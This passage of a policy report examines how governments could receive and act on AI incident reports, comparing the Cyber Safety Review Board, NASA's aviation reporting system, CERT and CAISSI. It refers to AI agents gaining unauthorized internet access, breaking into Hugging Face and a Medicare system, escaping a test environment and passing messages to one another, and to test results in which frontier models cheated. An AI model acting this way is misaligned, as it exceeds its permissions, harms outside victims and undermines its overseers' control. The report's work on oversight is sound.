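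HackerOne's clients are adopting the AI safe harbor at different times, which makes a fair comparison possible. Suppose that valid reports rise from 10 to 15 a month at companies that adopt it, and from 10 to 12 at similar companies that do not. The safe harbor would account for about three extra reports a month, provided that the adopters did not also raise their rewards. HackerOne would need to count first-time reporters and serious flaws separately, because a few regular reporters sending in more minor problems could also raise the total.

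Protection against suspension would be easier to test, because a developer controls who gets it. The developer could give protected accounts to a random half of 200 qualified applicants for six months. An outside panel would grade both groups' findings without knowing who was in which group, and would also count violations of the research rules. If the protected group found more serious flaws and broke the rules no more often, the developer would have little reason to refuse protection to similar researchers. The results would not cover anonymous users, who pose the greater risk of misuse.

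Developers could meanwhile publish how many accounts they suspend for testing safeguards, how many suspended users appeal, and how many get their accounts back. Researchers could keep a confidential register of the projects they abandoned and why. The Copyright Office will also need this kind of evidence, since the next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. Anyone who asks again for an exemption covering AI would have to find researchers who were stopped by section 1201 rather than by a closed account.

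## Can the same government help companies and punish them?

Safe harbors protect researchers from the companies whose products they test. Companies that report their own failures want similar protection from the government, because an honest report can also be used as evidence against them. Hoefer points out that engineers need to know which safeguards failed and when the company found out, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff saw before July is the best explanation of how the break-in at Hugging Face happened, but it would also give anyone suing the company a good starting point.

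Governments cannot remove this conflict, but they can give the jobs of helping and punishing to different people. They have tried three ways of doing this: an agency that offers help but cannot fine anyone, a board that investigates without assigning legal fault, and a separate body that receives reports in confidence and keeps them from the regulator.

### Agencies that mainly help

CISA cannot fine organizations for having let an intruder in. In 2023, it sent more than 1,200 warnings to organizations that ransomware gangs had entered but not yet locked out of their files. It relied largely on tips from security companies and researchers, which suggests that people are willing to talk to an agency that cannot impose such fines. But the tips were about other organizations' problems, so they are weaker evidence that a company would tell CISA about a failure of its own, particularly since a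 promise from CISA does not bind state attorneys general or the SEC. The subpoena power in CIRCIA would also make CISA less purely a helper.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organizations that hackers have attacked, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine them for failing to protect personal data. In September 2023, the two agreed that the NCSC would not pass on what an organization told it about an incident without first seeking the organization's consent. The ICO agreed to consider lower penalties for organizations that worked with the NCSC.

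The ICO seems to have kept its side of the agreement. In March 2025, it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack, about half of what it had first proposed. That October, it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million instead of £45 million. In both cases, it listed cooperation with the NCSC among its reasons for the reduction. But both companies had also improved their security and agreed to settle, so nobody outside the ICO can tell how much the cooperation lowered the fines.

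The ICO can accept this arrangement because British law separately requires organizations to tell it about serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The NCSC can therefore keep what an organization tells it confidential without hiding the breach from the regulator. An AI developer could similarly have to send a regulator a short notice that an incident had happened, and give the full account to a technical agency that was not allowed to pass it on.

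### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Security experts had long wanted an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates plane crashes, publishes its findings and cannot punish anyone. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. According to a ProPublica investigation, the Board had the NTSB's purpose but little of its independence. It sat inside DHS and had 15 unpaid members, eight of them federal officials and seven from the private sector. It could not subpoena anyone, because only Congress can grant that power.

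Biden told the Board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did. DHS said others had already studied the attack closely, and assigned the Board a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, software used by millions of computers. The Board's second review covered a criminal group called Lapsus$. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that DHS avoided SolarWinds because a review would have documented serious negligence by the government. Herr's Senate testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), mentions that possibility and also suggests that the Board, which had no subpoena power, might have been unable to get useful evidence. Either problem would seriously weaken a body that had to investigate an AI incident involving a government agency.

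The Board's third review was much more successful. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the hackers had a signing key, which Microsoft used to create the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in 2021. A separate flaw let passes made with the key open government and business accounts too.

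As with Hugging Face, a victim noticed first. The State Department detected the intrusion through an alert it had set up using access logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had obtained the key, and in September 2023 it published a likely explanation. By November it had admitted to the Board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the statement only on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board and eight days before the date on the Board's report. Microsoft still did not know then how the hackers had obtained the key.

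The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft promised to carry out all of the recommendations. The Board relied on voluntary briefings and documents from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, which suggests that investigators don't always need subpoenas. But Microsoft sells a great deal to the government and would have found it hard to refuse in public. A company with fewer government customers, or with more to hide, might have behaved differently.

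Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the Board should not include competitors of the company under review, and warned that other companies might be less cooperative. The Board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive, but she and two other private-sector members stepped aside from the Microsoft review. The four remaining private-sector members came from a bank, a phone company, a think tank and a security nonprofit. The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that private-sector members were also not allowed to tell their employers what they learned. These rules dealt with the most obvious conflicts, though the review lost three of the Board's seven outside experts. They did less to address conflicts among the federal members, who might have to judge their own agencies' mistakes.

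In 2023, DHS proposed a law that would have given the Board permanent status, full-time staff and limited power to issue subpoenas. Herr particularly praised a provision that would have barred regulators and plaintiffs from using information a company volunteered, but not information the Board had to subpoena. This would have given companies a reason to answer before the Board compelled them to. As of mid-2024, the proposal had no sponsor in Congress.

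The Board did not last long enough to get those powers. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into phone companies and targeted people including some close to Trump. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, saying that the new leadership should be able to decide the Board's future. That view is reasonable for a body that advises an administration, but much less so for one that investigates accidents, because its investigations may outlast the officials who ordered them.

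A dismissed member said the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any replacements to start over, because interview notes do not give the full context of what a witness said. A letter posted nine days later by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) described the dismissals' effect on the investigation as significant. The companies that had been talking to the Board also learned that a change of president could suddenly end an inquiry.

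### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines never got the warning.

After the crash, the FAA at first ran the new reporting system itself, but it was also the agency that suspended pilots' licenses. It soon arranged for NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it as proof that the pilot filed a report. The FAA then promises not to fine the pilot or suspend the license if all of these conditions hold:

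- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or doubts about the pilot's competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources and can put a violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the penalty. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the pilot's name attached, so the system doesn't protect someone who has done serious harm.

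Similar conditions would have worked quite well for OpenAI's incidents. Its agents' unauthorized internet access in late May was accidental and did no known harm, so a prompt report would have earned protection. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified, because it harmed another company and may have broken the law. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have lost any protection because it waited 26 days after discovering the intrusion to report it. Pilots lose their protection if they miss the aviation system's deadline, so they have a reason to report quickly even though nobody punishes them for not using the system.

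NASA's confidentiality would be harder to copy for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a report could reveal its source even without a name. The recipient would have to keep the report itself from regulators and prosecutors, which is a bigger promise than leaving out a name. The recipient could also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does. Under such a system, someone at OpenAI who disagreed with how the company handled the June 27 alert could have sent a report without approval from its lawyers.

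### Uber and SolarWinds

Protecting companies that come forward only makes sense if companies that stay silent run some risk. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, is the best-known executive prosecuted for concealing a breach. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about an earlier breach, Sullivan learned that hackers had stolen data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers a bounty and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. It did not tell the FTC, which was still investigating, or the people affected.

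Uber's new chief executive disclosed the theft a year later. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge gave him probation but warned that others who did the same should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach and cooperated. The government therefore punished an executive for misleading investigators, not a company for being hacked or reporting late.

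The penalty for concealment matters because a hidden incident may never come out. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company *R* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the company says nothing, there is a probability *p* that somebody finds out, and the company then pays *R* plus an extra penalty *F* for hiding it. A company that cared only about money would report when

*R* < *p*(*R* + *F*), or equivalently *F* > *R*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

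If one hidden incident in five comes out, the extra penalty has to be more than four times the cost of reporting. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in New York, would persuade a company facing those odds only if reporting cost it less than $250,000. Companies also care about their reputations and employ people with consciences, so they will sometimes report even when they would expect to save money by staying silent. Still, the formula shows why the industry and its critics are both partly right. Halving the cost of reporting has the same effect as doubling the penalty for silence, and a government can do both. It can also audit companies' logs to make hidden incidents more likely to come out.

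Punishment backfires if it teaches companies not to look for problems or write them down. Security officers feared that the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds would do this. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the SEC accused the company and its security officer, Tim Brown, of fraud, alleging that they knew about specific weaknesses and never told investors. Much of the evidence came from inside the company, including an engineer's 2018 warning that a remote login method was not secure. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders worried that security officers would stop documenting weaknesses if a regulator could use their honest assessments against them.

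In July 2024, a federal judge rejected most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the rejected claims concerned most of the company's public statements before the attack, its internal controls, and allegedly misleading announcements it made in December 2020, just after discovering the attack. The judge let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the rest of the case and gave up the right to bring it again, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion."

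The ruling is more reassuring for candid companies than the lawsuit was. The claim that survived was that SolarWinds told customers one thing while its employees told each other another. The court did not find against the company for its employees' honest descriptions of weaknesses or for its incomplete first account of the attack. AI developers face the same danger, since California requires them to publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks, and a regulator could use a log that contradicts the framework as evidence against them. They could avoid this by making more modest public claims, which would be a loss, or by living up to the claims they make.

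It is unclear how much either case has changed behavior. In a 2024 industry survey, about two-thirds of security chiefs said they were concerned about personal liability, but the survey cannot show whether that concern led them to report more or to write less down.

### When the government wants to use what it learns

Officials may also want to keep a company's information secret for their own purposes. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. It used a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly exploited for more than five years, telling Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March, the thieves published the tool in April, and the attack in May hit computers that did not have the fix.

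The NSA can argue, apparently correctly, that the flaw produced valuable intelligence for years and that Microsoft had repaired it before the attack. But the NSA was protecting its own access to foreign computers while leaving everyone else who used Windows exposed, and nobody outside the government had a say in the decision.

A group of about ten federal departments and agencies uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose newly discovered security flaws or keep them secret. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. Members consider how many people use the product, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or law enforcement. They are supposed to disclose the flaw unless there is an overriding reason not to. However, the NSA provides the group's secretariat, and agencies can withhold flaws from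 the group if they obtained them under a secrecy agreement with a contractor or a foreign government.

In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review. The figure does not show how long the NSA used those flaws before disclosing them, and the rest may well have been the most dangerous. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not publish how many it had kept secret.

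The October guidance invites AI developers to notify three agencies, including the NSA. A developer might tell the NSA how one of its agents broke out of a test environment, hoping the government would warn other companies. But the NSA could see the technique as a useful way into foreign networks. The 2017 rules give developers some protection because they exempt flaws that researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly. However, officials wrote the rules for flaws in ordinary hardware and software, and it is unclear whether the rules cover a jailbreak or a new model ability. Developers would be safer sending technical details to a civilian agency that had promised in writing to warn other companies. Britain's arrangement does not solve this problem, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

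The government can also use its powers against people for political reasons. Trump fired Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, in 2020 after Krebs said that year's election had been secure. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to revoke Krebs's security clearance, suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where he then worked, and review his conduct in government. The order accused Krebs of suppressing conservative views and of wrongly denying that the election was rigged. Krebs left SentinelOne a week later. When Reuters asked 33 large US companies with cybersecurity businesses about the order, only one commented.

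Krebs's case matters because companies that work closely with the government depend on clearances, contracts and goodwill, all of which the president can withdraw without going to court. The legal protections discussed so far would not have helped SentinelOne, because they mostly limit regulators and plaintiffs. The case did not involve an incident report, so it is not direct evidence about whether companies will file such reports.

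### Who would receive an AI developer's report?

CAISSI seems like a good place for confidential reports because its parent agency, NIST, cannot punish companies, much as NASA has no power over pilots. But CAISSI's independence has weakened during 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, cites two former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

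CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It stopped before the reported move, but around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI, so the timing doesn't show whether the White House was responsible. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. They may be right about the money, but a body that receives confidential reports has different needs from one seeking influence. The White House is negotiating with the AI companies, promoting American leadership in AI and threatening companies that fail to take responsibility. If CAISSI answers to the same people, a developer has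 no reason to believe that what it tells CAISSI's engineers will stay with them. The halt in publication makes this worse, because companies gain less from reporting if they never learn what others have reported.

The Super Intelligence Force's choice of Emil Michael to design its reporting process raises a different problem, because he is a senior official at the Pentagon, which is a customer of the companies that would be reporting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This relationship could lead to incomplete reports even if both sides act in good faith. A developer might hesitate to tell an important customer that its agents had ignored instructions, and the Pentagon might prefer not to publicize a serious fault in a system that its own staff had approved.

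There are arguments for involving the Pentagon, which has secure ways of handling secret information and would need to know quickly about a fault in a model it was using. A customer can also demand information that a regulator cannot. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the government consider requiring cloud companies to report foreign intrusions as a condition of their contracts. Similar clauses in AI contracts could cover near-misses without a new law. They would work best if the reports went to technical staff who had no say in the next contract. Otherwise, a developer would have to be candid about its failures with the people deciding whether to keep buying from it.

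### What separation would require

Three problems hurt the Cyber Safety Review Board: an official could dismiss its members by memo, it had no power to demand evidence, and DHS controlled what it investigated. A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 would address the first two. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five Senate-confirmed members serving five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses, but it would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault.

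The table compares Markey's proposal with the NTSB and two bodies that the executive branch created on its own. The figures for the Board and the NTSB come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB | Markey's proposed board | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Executive order | Law | Law | Commerce Department |
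| Leadership | 15 volunteers, whom DHS could dismiss | Five members with fixed terms | Five members with fixed terms, at most three from one party | A director with no fixed term |
| Can demand evidence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size | About 5 staff, $2.8 million | About 400 staff, $153 million | – | About $10 million a year |

Markey's bill might not have covered the July incident. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not clearly either. The board could also study near-misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might bring the incident within its authority, but a company that did not want an investigation could dispute that. A law that covered any control incident with an outside victim would be clearer.

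Fixed terms also don't guarantee that members will keep their seats. In May 2025, Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. A statute would at least require a president to dismiss members openly and one by one, and the staff and their evidence would remain. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that a draft House bill would also write CAISSI into law. That would make CAISSI harder to abolish but would not by itself stop officials from deciding what it publishes.

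Interest in a review board has since spread beyond Democrats. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a new proposal in November, along with others to set safeguards for federal AI agents and improve coordination between CISA and technology companies.

An independent board would be expensive. The NTSB's budget was about 55 times the Board's, but the NTSB investigates hundreds of crashes. A board for AI might investigate a dozen serious incidents a year. If it needed a tenth of the NTSB's budget, it would cost about $15 million, more than the government now spends on CAISSI. Silvers told ProPublica that an agency with its own professional staff would also take years to build and would draw scarce experts away from the rest of government. Losing those experts is a more serious concern for AI than it was for cybersecurity, because the government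 has fewer AI experts to spare.

Separation also slows enforcement. If prosecutors cannot use what a company told the investigators, they have to collect the evidence again, and engineers have to answer two sets of questions while still repairing the damage. Bommasani and colleagues wanted reports of harm from AI to help existing regulators use their powers and find gaps in them. Strict separation would prevent some of that, although the regulator could still receive the short notice and the published findings, and could start its own investigation if it suspected concealment.

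An agency that receives confidential reports may learn that other companies are about to repeat a dangerous mistake. In such cases, NASA sends the FAA and others an alert that describes the hazard without identifying who reported it. An AI agency could have done the same in June 2026 if OpenAI had told the agency then what OpenAI staff had seen in late May. Other developers could have checked their own tests without knowing which company the warning came from.

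## Can an agency act on reports without experts of its own?

At least two analysts read every report sent to NASA's aviation reporting system. Most of the analysts are retired pilots and air traffic controllers, so they can tell an ordinary slip from a hazard that will endanger the next crew. An AI agency that heard in June 2026 about agents passing messages to one another would have needed people with similar experience in AI, and even OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of those messages. Cybersecurity agencies have paid outsiders for this kind of judgment, left the work to industry, borrowed company staff and hired their own experts.

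### Paying an outside center

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. The Morris worm disrupted an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed it and wrote fixes within days, but nobody in government was responsible for distributing them, and many sites could not receive them by email because they had disconnected for safety.

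Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up what became the CERT Coordination Center. The university could hire specialists without following federal pay rules, and it had no power to punish the companies that called. The center handled 132 incidents in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the count because automated attacks had made it meaningless. By that time, DHS had set up its own response team, with the center as a partner.

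The center's work ended up in a police investigation even though a university ran the center. In 2014, researchers there studied ways to identify users of Tor, a network that hides where people are connecting from. The FBI subpoenaed information from that research and used it to find a suspect, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. A university center that collected AI developers' reports could receive the same kind of subpoena unless a law protected the reports.

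The government also pays MITRE, a nonprofit, to run CVE, a catalog that has numbered publicly known software flaws since 1999. The numbers let a hospital and its software supplier confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months just before it lapsed. Members of the catalog's board announced a foundation to make it independent of any single government, and the European Union opened its own database that May. An outside center can keep its experts while an agency loses staff, but it still depends on the government to renew its contract.

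NIST adds the analysis that makes many CVE entries useful, such as how severe a flaw is and which products contain it. In February 2024, it cut back this work sharply. By mid-May, more than 90 percent of the entries added since then had no analysis, according to the security firm VulnCheck. The CVE program was still numbering new reports, but anyone who relied on NIST to sort them had to look elsewhere. An AI agency with a broad reporting law and few analysts could also end up collecting more reports than it can analyze.

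### Leaving the work to industry

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, every infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for orders, so whoever controlled the worm could send commands to the machines by registering just one address. Security researchers worked out how the worm generated the list. Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses then formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses first. A new version in March 2009 could generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help.

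A later DHS-funded study of the group's lessons concluded that the group had largely kept the worm's creators from using the infected machines. The group was much less successful at cleaning those machines, and millions were still infected in 2010. Members also complained that the US government took what the group learned and gave little back, and one described the government's involvement, activity and knowledge as zero.

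The response to the Conficker worm is good evidence that companies can solve a hard technical problem quickly without waiting for officials. All of those companies wanted to stop the worm, though, and none of them had made it. Microsoft had made the flawed software, but it had released a fix before the worm appeared. In a control incident, the company that knows the most may be the one at fault. The Conficker cleanup also required reaching millions of computer owners who had never heard of the group, and its volunteers had neither the authority nor the staff to do that.

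### Borrowing and hiring staff

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre borrows experts through Industry 100, a program it began in 2017 to bring in 100 people from companies. They work part-time, from about a day a month to a few days a week, and their employers continue to pay them. Because they must have security clearance, the agency can discuss secret threats with people who know how a bank or a phone company works. The program costs the government little, but secondees may be unavailable in a crisis, when their employers need them too.

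The United States has tried to hire experts by paying more. In 2014, Congress let DHS create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity jobs, but the department didn't open it until November 2021. Under the new system, DHS could pay up to $255,800 a year, the vice president's salary at the time, and it aimed to fill 150 jobs in the first full year. There was also a bonus program meant to keep CISA's cybersecurity experts, but in September 2025 the department's inspector general found that it had paid more than 200 employees whose jobs were not directly about cybersecurity.

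By then, CISA had lost far more people than the new system had been meant to bring in. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, put the losses at roughly 1,000 by June 2025. David Stern, who had driven CISA's effort to warn ransomware victims early, left later, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. That effort relied on tips from security researchers, and a successor cannot gain years of personal trust from written records. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that CISA had become less responsive.

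CISA has begun to rebuild its staff. In September 2026 it was preparing to bring in about 250 people, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. They would replace about a quarter of the staff it had lost, but they were still waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, Greig reported. Specialists with other offers might reasonably hesitate to join an agency when the president proposes to cut more than three times as many jobs as it is filling.

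The lawmakers who asked for an investigation of the cuts are Democrats, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had not decided whether to investigate. Nobody has shown publicly how many warnings CISA missed or sent late because of the departures. But the number of people who left is undisputed, and it shows how quickly a government can lose expertise that took years to build.

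### Deciding what a report is for

An agency with few experts needs to be careful about what it asks for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026), by a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that officials should start from the decision they have to make. The decision determines how soon they need a report and what has to be in it. Without a decision in mind, agencies collect information because a law allows them to.

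US cybersecurity reporting grew without that discipline. By the government's count, 22 federal agencies require incident reports, using 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three accept another agency's form. Healey and Dab (2024), in *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations*, add that those agencies have 45 requirements in total, and that eight agencies have requirements for financial companies alone. A bank's security staff may therefore have to report the same break-in several times while they are still trying to stop it.

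The attack on Colonial Pipeline shows how to design a reporting form around its purpose. On May 7, 2021, the company discovered ransomware and shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel.

1. **Purpose.** Officials had to decide whether the region would run short of fuel and what to do about it. On May 9, the Transportation Department relaxed the limits on working hours for fuel truck drivers in 17 states and Washington, D.C.
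2. **Deadline.** To inform that decision, a report had to arrive within a day or so. A report filed 72 hours after the discovery, as CIRCIA would allow, could have arrived on May 10, a day late.
3. **Data fields.** The report needed to say what had stopped working, how long the company expected the shutdown to last, whether the attack was continuing and whom to call. The name of the ransomware, the flaw that let the attackers in and the size of the ransom could wait.

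Reports collected for different purposes need different deadlines. Healey and Dab point out that officials can wait weeks or months for data on whether security measures work, but CIRCIA requires that information within 72 hours too. This is partly because Congress never stated the law's purposes. In its draft rule, CISA had to infer them from the law's text and history. Its list includes spotting trends, warning others, helping victims, disrupting attackers and supporting research.

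The Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, anticipated this difficulty in its *Framework for Cyber Incident Reporting*, which SolarWinds also signed. The framework asked CISA to state its purposes and proposed a form with three layers. Anyone could complete the first, which covers who was attacked, when, and how it affected the business. The second varies with the type of incident, and the third asks for technical details only from victims with experts who can supply them. Victims could send updates as they learned more, much as Arnold and Llerena propose for AI developers.

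Agencies often fail to get basic facts. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the Defense Department had incomplete data on the incidents its own staff reported. According to The Record's *Majority of DOD cyber incident reports are incomplete, GAO finds*, 91 percent of the reports in one system between 2015 and 2021 lacked the date of discovery, so the department could not tell whether people were reporting on time. The department's manual called for 46 pieces of information, but the system did not require all of them. Someone who used the discovery date to make a decision each month would probably have noticed that it was missing.

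CISA is now asking for more technical detail. Mascellino reported that in November 2026 the agency added fields based on ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques, to its form. These fields should help analysts link attacks by the same group. They would be less useful for a control incident, because they would record how an agent got through a barrier but not why it tried.

The same method can be applied to AI incidents, and it shows which decisions need experts.

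| Decision | How soon | What the report must contain | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a victim to close a way in | Hours | The system affected, when the agent entered, a contact at the developer | A duty officer with a good list of phone numbers |
| Ask other developers to stop a similar test | Days | The tasks, instructions and time limits; which safeguards were off; what the agents did | People who have designed or run such tests |
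| Judge whether a type of safeguard works | Months | Comparable data on many incidents and near-misses | Researchers who can test models themselves |

An agency without AI experts could therefore have helped in the Medicare case, where Services Australia needed only a prompt message. It could not have done much with a report of the June 27 alert at OpenAI, because a useful response required understanding what the alert meant and warning others about the test. Most of the argument for a broad reporting duty depends on decisions like these, about what a report means and whom to warn.

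Healey and Dab describe the same limit in banking. Bank regulators have supervisors working inside the largest banks and access to information that they usually cannot share with other agencies, while CISA has far fewer people who could interpret a bank's report. CISA can at least ask a bank regulator for help, but no US agency has supervisors inside the AI developers.

### Knowing whom to call

Even the duty officer in the first row of the table needs to know other responders. In April 2024, CISA ran Cyber Storm IX, a three-day exercise in which more than 2,200 people responded to fictional attacks, mostly on food and farming companies. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) concluded that responders who already knew each other made contact sooner and shared information more freely. Organizations without such relationships reported later and had more trouble containing the damage. State governments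 preferred to deal with people they knew at CISA's regional offices.

Participants also wanted a personal reply when they filed a report, and said it would encourage them to report faster and in more detail. Replying would take an agency very little effort. The evidence is the participants' opinion after an exercise, and CISA did not compare organizations that had contacts with similar ones without them. But OpenAI's email to a general inbox in Canberra met the sort of delay the participants had in mind.

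The exercise also found that foreign governments were unsure whom to contact at CISA during an incident, because several of its offices work with other countries. This applies to the Medicare case, because a US developer whose agent enters a foreign government's system may have to ask US officials for help in finding the right person abroad. Those officials should identify the contacts in advance. DiMolfetta reported that CISA is giving priority to regional staff as it rebuilds. That should restore some of the relationships it lost. There are few enough frontier AI developers that one official could meet the response teams at all of them within a month.

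### What CAISSI has to work with

CAISI is the obvious place in the US government for AI expertise, but it is small. It has roughly $10 million from Congress, which would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing if each cost about $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space. Most federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while a frontier developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that, much of it in shares.

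The center's leadership has also been unstable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The reported move of three senior officials to the White House would take experienced managers away from a small staff.

Even so, the center has produced useful work. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the center's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although this is the company's own account of a success, it describes government testers finding flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed. The testers could do this because OpenAI gave them access and they knew both ordinary hacking and AI.

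UK AISI can do more because its budget is almost nine times as large. It has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to CNAS, in July 2026 it published tests in which every frontier model it examined cheated or tried to. The British government therefore knew of the general problem without a report from any company.

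UK AISI knew that models cheat, but it could not predict or prevent the July incident because it did not know that a particular developer was running a test with unsolvable tasks and weak barriers. If OpenAI had sent it a report in June, the institute's experts would have been well placed to understand it. The British and American centers have worked together on testing, so the United States could also ask the institute for help with a difficult report if confidentiality rules allowed it.

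The White House recognized part of the problem in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan told NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that incident response teams would have standards, procedures and equipment for AI. Raunak and Cihon cite the plan's example of equipment, "fly-away kits", which are the tools a team carries to a victim's site. They proposed updating NIST's existing guidance for attacks on AI systems and writing new recommendations for harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction.

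The workshop where they presented this took place in May 2026, ten months after the plan. NIST published its summary, IR 8621, at the start of November. Much of the summary concerns work still to be done, including updating the guidance, creating resources to help developers prepare for incidents, and agreeing on the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. In the meantime, NIST, NSA and CISA had published their ten voluntary practices. The participants' views can improve a guide, but someone still has to use the kit and know what to look for in a model's transcripts.

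CISA has more experience than NIST in running incident responses. It helped write the October practices, but Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it was absent when the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force. Leaving CISA out makes some sense if officials see AI incidents mainly as a question of how models behave, which CISA knows little about. But an incident like July's would need both CISA and CAISSI, whose AI experts have never run a national emergency.

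### Anthropic's risk report

Outside experts such as METR can do some of this work. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or training.

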